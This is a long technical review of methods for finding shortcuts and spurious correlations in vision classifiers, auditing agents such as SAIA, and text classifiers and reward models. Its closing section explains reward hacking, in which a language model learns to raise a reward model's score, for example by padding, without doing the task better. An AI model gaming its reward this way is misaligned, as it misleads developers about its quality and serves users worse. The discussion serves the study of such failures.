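A classifier that takes CLIP image embeddings as input can also take the CLIP embedding of a phrase. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) list attributes, combine them into phrases such as "a gull in a forest", and see which phrases the classifier gets wrong. Their method, DrML, could expose a shortcut that causes no test errors, because people can describe a combination that none of their images contain.

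One obstacle is that CLIP puts images and text in separate regions of the space. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between them is roughly a constant vector *g*, so an image embedding *x* and the embedding *y* of its caption satisfy *x* ≈ *y* + *g*. A linear classifier with weights *w* then gives

*w* · *x* ≈ *w* · *y* + *w* · *g*

The gap is also nearly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ. Weight along *g* therefore doesn't help the classifier tell images apart, and a penalty on large weights removes it. This makes *w* · *g* about zero, so the image and the caption get nearly the same score. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each text embedding, improves the match further.

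Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions from text with results on real images. One classifier was trained on the Waterbirds photographs. Another learned to recognise shapes from a training set of only orange triangles and green squares.

| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Land birds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
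| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The text predictions correctly identify the first four slices as the worst. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correct finding because the classifier had never seen that colour, but the classifier got 98.6% of them right, so this was a false alarm. Text can suggest which images to collect, but the images are still needed to check the predictions.

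DrML also needs someone to list the attributes, and it works only on classifiers built on a shared embedding. Zhang and colleagues add that low-level properties such as texture and orientation are hard to put into words.

### Keywords from captions

A captioning model removes the need for a list of attributes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, caption the images of a class that a model gets wrong and extract the most common keywords. Their method, Bias-to-Text, then scores each keyword *a* by

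*s*(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong images) − sim(*a*, correct images)

where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the images. A word that suits every image in the class scores near zero. For water birds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" −0.09. On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" came up for ants that a CLIP classifier mistook for bees.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the model's accuracy on water birds that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it seems, because they use the same CLIP similarities to compute the score and to select the matching images. The two numbers would be strongly correlated even if CLIP associated the keyword with the wrong images.

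A more convincing experiment used the keywords to sort training images into groups, then retrained the Waterbirds classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, compared with 89.9% using the true background labels, so the keywords evidently captured the background well.

Keywords work less well when a failure comes from something missing. With the tag-only knee model, a captioner might mention the tag on a healthy knee, but it would rarely point out that an arthritic knee has none.

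### Comparing two sets of images

Single keywords also can't express a relation such as "people posing with large missiles". VisDiff, the method that Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, returns whole phrases. It takes two sets of images, such as a model's errors and its correct answers, and looks for descriptions that fit the first set better:

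1. Draw 20 images from each set and caption them.
2. Give the captions to a language model (GPT-4) and ask for differences.
3. Repeat with new samples, and pool the suggestions.
4. Use CLIP to measure how well each suggestion separates the two full sets. Drop suggestions with no statistically significant difference, and rank the rest.

The language model is given only a few captions at a time, so it may suggest a difference that exists only in that sample. The last step can detect such errors because it uses all the images.

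Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In the hardest group, which included pairs such as people doing yoga and people meditating in the mountains, its first suggestion scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches. Each of these sets was unmixed, whereas a model's errors usually have several causes. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets, the score for the first suggestion fell from 63% to 49%. VisDiff relies on models from 2023. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), a system that describes whole sets of images, also reports strong results on this kind of task.

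Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both misclassified with pictures that they classified correctly. One of the top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". The researchers then used a separate object detector to find pictures with people. ResNet-50 was right on 67.2% of these and 70.0% of pictures without people, while ResNet-101 was right on 68.8% and 72.3%. The description pointed to a real difference, but a small one, of about three points. VisDiff ranks phrases by how well they separate two sets of images, so a high-ranking phrase may correspond to only a small loss of accuracy.

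### Asking a language model for likely shortcuts

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from what is typical of a model's correct answers. If a model relies on a tag, the tag should be more common among the arthritic knees it gets right, so this approach can describe a failure caused by a missing feature. For each class, LADDER works as follows:

1. Translate the audited model's own embeddings into a space shared by images and text.
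2. Subtract the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. Find the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference in a collection of captions or medical reports.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, which suggests attributes that the audited model may rely on and writes test sentences for each.
5. Use the test sentences to pick out images that seem to lack the attribute, and check whether the error rate on them is at least 10% higher than for the whole class.

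The language model contributes general knowledge, such as which phrases in a radiology report refer to the same device, and is never given an image. The reports can come from a different hospital's patients, because the method doesn't need a report for each image.

LADDER suggested chest tubes as a possible shortcut for a classifier that detects pneumothorax. Doctors use these tubes to treat the condition, so a tube on the X-ray often means someone has already diagnosed it. The classifier found about 98% of the cases with a tube and 31% of those without. The size of the gap is uncertain because Ghosh and colleagues also list a score of 60.3% for the standard classifier on patients without tubes, possibly from a different measure or split of the data. Untreated cases may also be milder and harder to see, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier uses the tube.

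LADDER's results depend on the text it searches. In one test, it found that the shortcut was a yellow box to the left of a red box, but the captions already described where the boxes were. On chest X-rays, it worked better with real reports than with descriptions written by medical vision-language models.

### SPELUNKA

The methods above compare a model's errors with its correct answers, or at least need a label to test against. A model that ranks images for a search query may have neither, because nobody has defined the correct order for a query such as "person". Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look instead for things that are unusually common or rare among the top results:

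1. Collect images of one concept, such as people, and caption them all.
2. Use a language model to extract *entities* from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and merge those that mean the same thing.
3. Have the audited model rank the images for a query, and take the top *k*.
4. For each entity, subtract its frequency in the whole set from its frequency in the top *k*.
5. Resample the images 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for this shift. Report entities whose interval excludes zero, usually with a minimum shift of 5 percentage points.

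FairFace is a collection of portraits. When researchers searched it for "person" with a model called AIMv2, smiling people were 12.3 points more common in the top results than in the whole set, and Asian women were 18.7 points more common. Since every image shows a person, neither attribute should make an image a better match.

#### When the captioner makes mistakes

The frequencies come from captions, and captioners miss things and invent others. Suppose the captioner mentions an entity in a fraction *a* of the images that contain it (its true positive rate) and a fraction *b* of those that don't (its false positive rate). If the entity is really in a fraction *p* of the whole set, its expected frequency in the captions is

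*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

If it is really in a fraction *q* of the top results, its expected frequency in their captions is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the lone *b*:

observed shift = (*a* − *b*)(*q* − *p*) = (*a* − *b*) × true shift

A captioner that mentions the entity more often when it is present than when it is absent should shrink the shift without changing its sign. Parent and colleagues conclude that captioner bias doesn't change the direction of their findings.

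But the derivation uses the same *a* and *b* for the top results and the whole set. The top results may be clearer or more typical pictures, where smiles are easier to see, so the captioner may mention smiles more reliably. The table shows what happens if *b* stays at 0.1 and *a* is 0.7 for the whole set.

| *a* in the top results | True frequency, top and whole set | Frequency in captions, top and whole set | True shift | Observed shift |
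|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% and 30% | 40% and 28% | +20 points | +12 points |
| 0.9 | 30% and 30% | 34% and 28% | 0 | +6 points |
| 0.9 | 25% and 30% | 30% and 28% | −5 points | +2 points |

In the second row, the audited model has no preference, yet the entity shows a rise large enough to pass the 5-point minimum. In the third row, the measured change has the wrong sign. More images won't fix this, because the error is in the captions. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioners, but all three might do better on clear pictures. A more direct check would be to label some images from each group by hand and estimate *a* and *b* separately.

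Small samples add a second source of error. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed shift is within

ε = √(½(1/*k* + 1/*n*) ln(4/δ))

of (*a* − *b*) times the true shift, where *n* is the size of the whole set. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 15 points. This is a worst-case bound, so smaller shifts can still be real, but it doesn't guarantee the sign of the 12-point shift in the first row.

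#### How well it works

Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second face dataset, UTKFace, to test whether the shifts came from the models and not just from FairFace. The shifts had the same sign on both datasets for 14 of 15 entity-model pairs, but some nearly disappeared on UTKFace. For one CLIP model, the shift for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. Matching signs also don't rule out captioner errors, since a captioner that makes the same mistakes on both datasets would produce false shifts with the same sign.

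A test with a known change to the images gives stronger evidence. Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television pictures grey and had a CLIP model rank them for "expensive". None of the top 20 were grey, which would happen by chance about one time in a million, and SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey pictures returned to roughly their normal frequency. The method can therefore find a strong preference when the captions mention the relevant feature.

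They also report an average AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.93 for predicting which images the audited model would place in its top 5% for a query. For each query, they took the 16 entities with the largest shifts, measured how similar each image was to them, and gave these 16 numbers to a classifier. On average, the classifier scored a random top image above a random other image 93% of the time, which is not a success rate for finding shortcuts. A method adapted from Domino had an average AUROC of about 0.79.

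This shows that the entities together carry a lot of information about the ranking, but not that each one affects it or that any of them is spurious. For a query such as "jewelry", some of the most informative entities could be good evidence of jewellery. Repeating the test with 16 randomly chosen entities would show how much selecting entities by shift contributes.

### What the words leave out

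If the captions never mention hospital tags, *a* and *b* are both zero, and the observed shift is zero however strongly the model prefers tagged images. Bias-to-Text and VisDiff also can't suggest a feature that doesn't appear in the captions. Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web data may produce uninformative captions for medical and satellite images. The choice of captioner mattered even on Waterbirds. All five captioners they tried led to "forest" and "beach", but their default one missed "ocean" and "boat", which three of the others found.

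Text from other sources can fill some of these gaps. Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the file headers of mammograms, and it suggested a header setting that determines whether low pixel values appear white or black, which a caption would be unlikely to mention. The classifier's accuracy differed by 10% between the setting's two values.

A description can also be fluent but fit the images only loosely. Ghosh and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, criticise Domino and FACTS for producing slices whose images don't share consistent attributes. Such slices still get a description, because some phrase is always the closest match. The user study by Johnson and colleagues suggests that even a close fit isn't enough.

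Some labels name what a picture resembles instead of what is in it. When Kim and colleagues tested a classifier on images with artificial frost, one of the keywords was "window", apparently because the frost made the pictures look as if taken through frozen glass. For wardrobes photographed in low-income homes, a keyword was "cave", because many of them stood in dark places. An engineer who took these words literally would collect pictures of windows and caves, and might find that the classifier handles them well.

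## Agents that propose and test hypotheses

A caption or keyword describes existing images, so it can fit them for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital prints tags on 80% of its side views of arthritic knees but only 20% of its front views, and the model answers "arthritis" if an image has a tag and "healthy" if it doesn't. Someone who looks at ten images of each view might conclude that the model recognises arthritis from the side but misses it from the front. This rule predicts the model's answer for 16 of the 20 images. But on ten new side views and ten new front views without tags, the model answers "healthy" every time, so the rule is right for only 10.

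After the second test refutes the rule, the tester returns to the first images to look for another difference. The methods in this section repeat this process of stating a hypothesis, finding or making images that could refute it, running the model on them, and revising the hypothesis. A person makes the decisions in the earliest method, and an *agent* makes them in the later ones. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own next step and can use tools such as an image generator.

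### AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe a tool called AdaVision. It works as follows:

1. The user names a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a web collection of 5 billion images with text.
2. The audited model processes the pictures, and the user marks some of its answers as pass, fail or off-topic.
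3. The tool searches again for pictures that match the topic and also resemble the failures.
4. A small classifier, trained on the user's marks, puts likely failures first. The user marks more answers, and the search repeats.
5. When the user has finished with a topic, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones, based on the topics that failed most often.

For step 3, the tool mixes the embeddings of up to three marked images into one vector *q*ᵢ, and combines it with the embedding *q*ₜ of the topic's name:

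*q* = (sin((1 − λ)θ) *q*ᵢ + sin(λθ) *q*ₜ) / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the search uses only the words, and at λ = 0 it uses only the images.

In a user study, 40 people with graduate-level training spent 15 to 20 minutes testing models with AdaVision and the same time with a plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two separate problems using AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search. Some of the problems look like shortcuts. For example, a large vision transformer associated kitchen countertops with microwaves, and made mistakes when there was no microwave. Others were hard cases, such as stop signs partly covered by snow.

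Gao and colleagues also tested the transformer on new images that matched the topics. It failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics, compared with 7.3% and 8.6% for descriptions from two versions of Domino. The comparison excluded Domino descriptions that made no sense or left out the object, which were 33.3% of the descriptions from one version and 61.6% from the other.

Part of this gap comes from selection, because the comparison used only the five AdaVision topics per class with the most failures. The new images also came from LAION-5B, like the original ones. But AdaVision's topics still had a failure rate of 23.3% on pictures from Google Images, so the problems were not specific to LAION-5B.

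AdaVision can find only failures on images in its collection, LAION-5B, and the user or GPT-3 has to suggest a topic close enough to retrieve those images. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit specialised fields such as medicine.

### MAIA

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) use an agent called MAIA to both propose and test hypotheses. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for generating and editing images, finding the real images that most activate part of a network, and summarising results. It can investigate what a single neuron responds to or look for a classifier's failures.

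Researchers still use MAIA, for example to name the visual concepts that a network has learned (*AnyBottle*, 2026). Its instructions are to run small experiments and answer when it is confident, and the system prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. The agent therefore mostly decides when it has enough evidence, and it will stop too early if it becomes confident prematurely.

### SAIA

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, add a check on the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user gives it a vision model and a concept, such as "teddy bear", and SAIA writes short programs that use these tools:

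- a function that returns the audited model's score for any image
- a search for the real images with the highest scores
- an image generator and an image editor
- a summariser that reports what a set of images has in common
- a describer that isn't told the current hypothesis
- a notebook for images and results.

When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it has to pass a *self-evaluation*:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images should show the object, but only the first ten should have the attribute that SAIA named.
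2. An image generator draws them, and the audited model scores them.
3. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA stops.
4. If not, SAIA studies the 20 images and their scores alongside ten high-scoring real images. It then lists new hypotheses and starts experimenting again.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. Its self-evaluation showed that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so it changed its hypothesis. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

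This check can reject an attribute that has no effect, but it can't always separate an attribute's effect from that of something that appears with it. If the generator had put a child in every classroom picture and in none of the others, "educational settings" would have passed.

### Models with planted dependencies

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependencies. They didn't train these models to learn a shortcut. Instead, each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. If the detector gives the object a score of *s*, the combined model returns:

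- *s* if the attribute is present
- (1 − α)*s* if it is absent.

If there is no object, the model returns a low random score. The paper calls α a multiplier, but its statement that higher values mean stronger reliance is true only if α is the fraction of the score removed. For a bird detector that depends on beaches, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 elsewhere at α = 0.9, and 0.40 at α = 0.5.

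They compared SAIA with three alternatives that have no self-evaluation. One describes the highest-scoring real images in a single pass. Another is a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model. The third runs ten such agents and keeps the best answer.

The main measure, the *predictiveness score*, is the share of 20 generated images for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended well above all three alternatives. But this measure closely resembles the self-evaluation SAIA uses to revise its answers, which gives SAIA an advantage. The comparison with the ten-agent method is fairer, because that method also picks its answer by predictiveness.

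In the other, more independent measure, GPT-4 read the true description of a model and chose which of two answers was closer to it. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's answer 59–62% of the time, depending on the alternative. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. So self-evaluation seems to help, but by this measure the improvement is modest.

Li and colleagues also built ten models that depend on two attributes. Five need both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and the other five need only one.

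| Models | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes needed | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The second kind is harder because each attribute hides the other's effect. Moving a wooden bench off the beach doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing a wooden bench on the beach with a metal one. The score drops only when an experiment removes both attributes. For this model, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent also tends to stop once it has found one attribute.

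### CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also examined two ordinary models, CLIP and a self-driving version of the object detector YOLOv8. Li and colleagues then collected real photographs with and without the attributes that SAIA had reported. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and concept | Attribute SAIA reported | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
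| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Results on real photographs match SAIA's findings in every case, and for YOLOv8 the gaps are much larger than on the generated images. The evidence for CLIP is weaker, because the gap for teachers is only 0.02 on real photographs, and the gap for a fifth concept, wine glasses, shrank from 0.06 to 0.01.

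The pedestrian result would matter most in practice, since a car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. But photographs without a crosswalk may differ in other ways, for instance by showing people farther away or in worse light. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

For CLIP, it is unclear whether the attributes are shortcuts at all. A laboratory may be the only sign in a picture that someone is a scientist, so it could be proper evidence for the caption "A picture of a scientist". Li and colleagues leave this judgement to the user.

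### When the truth runs against expectation

About 30 of the planted dependencies reverse a common association. For example, one detector responds more strongly to aprons on men, and another to glasses on young people. SAIA's descriptions of these models scored lower on predictiveness than its descriptions of models with the usual associations, but still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior beliefs limit which hypotheses it considers and make it favour evidence that confirms them.

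This is plausible, but the image generator has similar biases. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If a tie detector depends on the wearer being a woman, nearly all these pictures will get low scores, and the agent won't be able to compare men with women to see that gender matters. The images used to calculate predictiveness also come from a generator, so even a correct description could score lower if the generator struggles with unusual combinations. The lower scores therefore don't show how much of the problem comes from the agent's own beliefs.

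Li and colleagues tested how bias in the image generator affects SAIA, using a tie detector whose output depends on whether the picture shows a man. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in a set share of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency at every share they tried, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. In another test, they blanked out half of the prompts, so the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. Unrelated pictures are easier to detect than a skew toward men, however, because the agent would expect to see a man in a tie.

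SAIA's instructions also encourage it to find biases, since they describe its task as revealing the classifier's biases and list the kinds it might find. Every model in the benchmark has a planted dependency, so the benchmark can't show how often SAIA would report one that doesn't exist. Running SAIA on the same detectors with α = 0 would measure this.

### When nothing is wrong

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) included models with nothing wrong, but it studied deployment errors, not shortcuts. Deployment errors are mistakes made when moving a model to a new system, such as reversing the colour channels or storing weights in the wrong order. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the model's weights and run the model up to 50 times on a small pool of images. It then had to say whether the model had a fault and, if so, explain it and repair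 it by editing the weights.

In all 21 runs on fault-free models, the agent reported no fault and never edited the weights. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13%, and the runs covered only a few different models. The agent was also told that there might be no fault and that editing a sound model could only make it worse, which made restraint easier than it is under SAIA's instructions.

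In 4 of the 162 runs on faulty models, the agent reported a fault that didn't exist, such as corrupted stored statistics. One of these runs involved an object detector whose score had fallen from 0.38 to 0.08. The agent detected a problem, used 36 of its 50 model runs without finding the cause, and then tried to repair something that wasn't broken. The edit didn't change the score.

The agent also missed real faults. It reported that nothing was wrong in 11 of the 120 runs on faulty models in which it had not been told that a fault existed. All 11 involved models without reliable stored statistics about their normal internal activity. Li, Cai and colleagues tested whether the lack of statistics explained the misses by running the agent on 12 faulty vision transformers. It missed the faults in four of them without the statistics and in none with them.

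Statistics like these would not help find a shortcut. If a model learned to rely on hospital tags during training, its activity on similar images will match the stored statistics. An agent looking for shortcuts has no comparable record of how the model should behave, so it has to judge from knowledge of the task. The low rates of false alarms and misses may therefore not carry over to shortcuts.

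Finding one fault also made the agent less likely to find another. In one test, models had both scrambled channels and a flipped filter. On two of the three model types, the agent missed the flipped filter in all 12 runs. It tended to attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to noise or to the data. An auditor who finds one shortcut with an agent should therefore repair it, or at least control for it, and search again.

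The same study gives the best evidence for using an agent when nobody knows what to look for. After the main experiments, Li, Cai and colleagues wrote an ordinary script that tested for the known kinds of fault. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, nearly as many as the agent's 33. They then created 15 models with five new kinds of fault that the script didn't cover. The agent repaired all 15 and the script repaired 4. Adding five tests to the script would probably close the gap, but someone would first have to think of testing for those faults.

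### Cost and repeatability

A SAIA run of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. At three rounds per class, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 500 to 1,000 hours. For Neuhaus and colleagues, a person inspected network components for the same classes in about 13 hours, not counting computing time. An agent is therefore more practical for a few important classes than for a complete audit. Li, Cai and colleagues report that a run of their agent took from minutes to an hour, but they didn't measure its cost.

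The verdict from a single run is also unreliable. Li, Cai and colleagues ran their agent twice on the same 12 faulty vision transformers, without extra statistics either time, and its verdict changed for two of them. In one case, the agent first found and repaired the fault after running the model three times, but on the second attempt it ran the model 11 times and concluded that nothing was wrong.

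Repeating the run helps only if the agent's mistakes are random. The agent missed four of the 12 faults on the first run and three of those four again on the second. Agreement between runs that use the same language model and image generator is also weak evidence, because both runs may overlook the same hypothesis.

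## Finding shortcuts in text classifiers and reward models

In text, a suspected shortcut can be written as a rule that a computer checks exactly, such as "the text contains 'never'" or "the answer has more than 300 words". An auditor can run hundreds of these rules over a whole dataset with little compute and no captioner. The difficulty is that almost every word correlates with some label.

Suppose a task has three equally common labels, and a word appears with the first label 36% of the time instead of 33.3%. If the word occurs 100 times, chance easily explains the gap, which is about 0.6 standard errors. If it occurs 10,000 times, the same gap is 5.7 standard errors. Even tiny imbalances are therefore statistically significant in a large dataset.

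### Whether every such correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in tasks that require a full understanding of language, all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious. One such task is *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The word "never" can appear in a hypothesis with any of the three labels, so it shouldn't predict the label by itself. If it does, the reason is probably how people wrote the examples. Gardner and colleagues also argue that human biases make realistic datasets deviate further from this ideal as they grow, and show that even fairly mild biases affect models.

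This argument doesn't extend to every text task. In film reviews, "terrible" correlates with negative reviews because it helps make them negative. Even in natural language inference, a model has to respond to "never" because the word changes what the sentence means, but it shouldn't answer "contradiction" because of that word regardless of the premise.

Calling every correlation spurious also doesn't help an auditor identify the ones that matter. A correlation is a shortcut in the *data* if a model could use it to get the right label without doing the task. It is a shortcut in a *model* only if that model relies on it, and two models trained on the same data can differ in whether they do.

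### From candidate rules to a 2×2 table

*UNMASK* tests for the two kinds of shortcut separately. The first half of the method looks only at the data. For natural language inference, it used 5,000 training examples from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs:

1. **Propose rules.** GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false.
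2. **Repair and merge them.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Removing duplicates and rules that still don't work reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. **Test them on discovery data.** The method runs every rule on 70% of the examples and tests its association with each label, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries.
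4. **Test the survivors again.** A rule has to remain significant on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts.
5. **Select ten.** The method drops rules that match over 90% of a label's examples, because they may define the label, and rules that predict it poorly. It then ranks the rest by a mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

The table shows how step 4 works for the rule "the hypothesis contains a negation word". The counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

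| Validation examples | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 158 | 139 | 297 |
| Without negation | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The odds of contradiction are 158/139 ≈ 1.14 with a negation word and 342/861 ≈ 0.40 without one. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second, or 2.86, and a value of 1 would mean no association. The rule's precision is 158/297 = 53%, and its coverage of contradictions is 158/500 = 32%.

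*Fisher's exact test* calculates how surprising this table would be if negation and label were unrelated. It keeps the totals fixed and gives the probability of finding *k* contradictions among the 297 examples with negation:

*P*(*k*) = C(500, *k*) × C(1,000, 297 − *k*) / C(1,500, 297)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. We would expect 297 × 500/1,500 = 99 contradictions, and the probability of getting 158 or more is far below one in a billion.

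A large odds ratio can come from very little data. The top-ranked rule requires a word such as "always" or "every" in the premise and one such as "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio is 10.01, but judging from the published figures, it matched only about six validation examples, five of them contradictions.

### Testing whether the model uses the rule

The second half of the method examines a particular model. It first checks whether the model predicts "contradiction" too often when a negation word is present but the true label is something else. If so, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be. For each accepted rewrite, the method measures

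Δ*p* = *p*(label | rewritten text) − *p*(label | original text)

where *p* is the model's probability for the label associated with the rule. The model counts as relying on the rule if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

*UNMASK* applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts on this task earlier research had documented. It confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results for three random seeds. Five of the rules were:

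| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
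| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Independent evidence supports the word-overlap result. On a test set of sentence pairs that share words but don't entail each other, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for RoBERTa.

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used only 27 pairs of texts. It had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size measured, so the model may well use the rule. *UNMASK* presents the result as proof that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in its data, which is true in general but not established by this test.

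The rewrites can also make a model seem to rely on a shortcut more than it does. By a strict count, five of the 50 rewrites that a human reviewer checked no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the rewrites turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 70 points on those, the average would fall by 7 points even if the model used no shortcut. This could account for most of the result for negation, though not for word overlap. When patterns occur together, the method also removes them in the same rewrite, so the fall for each rule is an upper limit on that rule's own effect.

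### Sentiment words and insults

In two collections of film reviews, the first half of the method selected words such as "stupid" and "superb". Of the 20 rules, 13 had enough examples to test on BERT, and none passed. *UNMASK* treats this as the correct result because such words express the sentiment the task measures.

But a review rewritten to stay negative still contains other negative words, so BERT's probability may hardly change even if BERT normally uses "stupid" as evidence. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on any one of these patterns, but not that the method can distinguish proper evidence from a shortcut.

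In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, six of the ten rules the method selected involved words for religious, racial or sexual identity. Removing these patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 to 52 percentage points in one BERT model. The method found this serious shortcut without any identity labels. A simpler search, which ranked single words by their correlation with toxicity, found only insults.

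However, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" caused the largest fall, 67 points. The method puts this rule on the same list, although an insult is surely relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

The method also can't find a shortcut that nobody can express as a rule over the text, such as a subtle difference in style or topic.

### Why shortcuts in reward models spread

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked which one they prefer. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, training typically minimises

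−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. If preferred answers also tend to be longer, giving extra points for length reduces this loss, even if people preferred those answers for their accuracy.

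Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. The language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas an image classifier's shortcut doesn't change the images it receives. Padding that was uncommon in the original data can therefore become common in the language model's answers. This is one form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

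### What UNMASK found in RewardBench2

*UNMASK* ran the first half of its method on RewardBench2, a benchmark of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Answer longer than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.11 |
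| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Preferred answers | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred answers | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answers | 22.7 |

The paper's discussion links the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but its detailed list gives that figure for the narrower pattern in the table. The precision was 1.00, which suggests that every matching answer was preferred. An ordinary odds ratio would then be infinite, so the exact figure probably depends on how the calculation handles a zero count.

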